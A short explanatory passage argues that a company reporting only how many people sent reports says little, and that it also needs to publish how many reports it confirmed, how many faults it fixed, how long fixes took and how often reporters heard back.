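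A company's published figures can help outsiders tell the difference. If the company in the sorting example announced only that 10,000 people had sent reports, outsiders wouldn't know whether it had listened to them. It should also publish how many reports it confirmed, how many faults it fixed, how long the fixes took, and how often it told people what happened to their reports.
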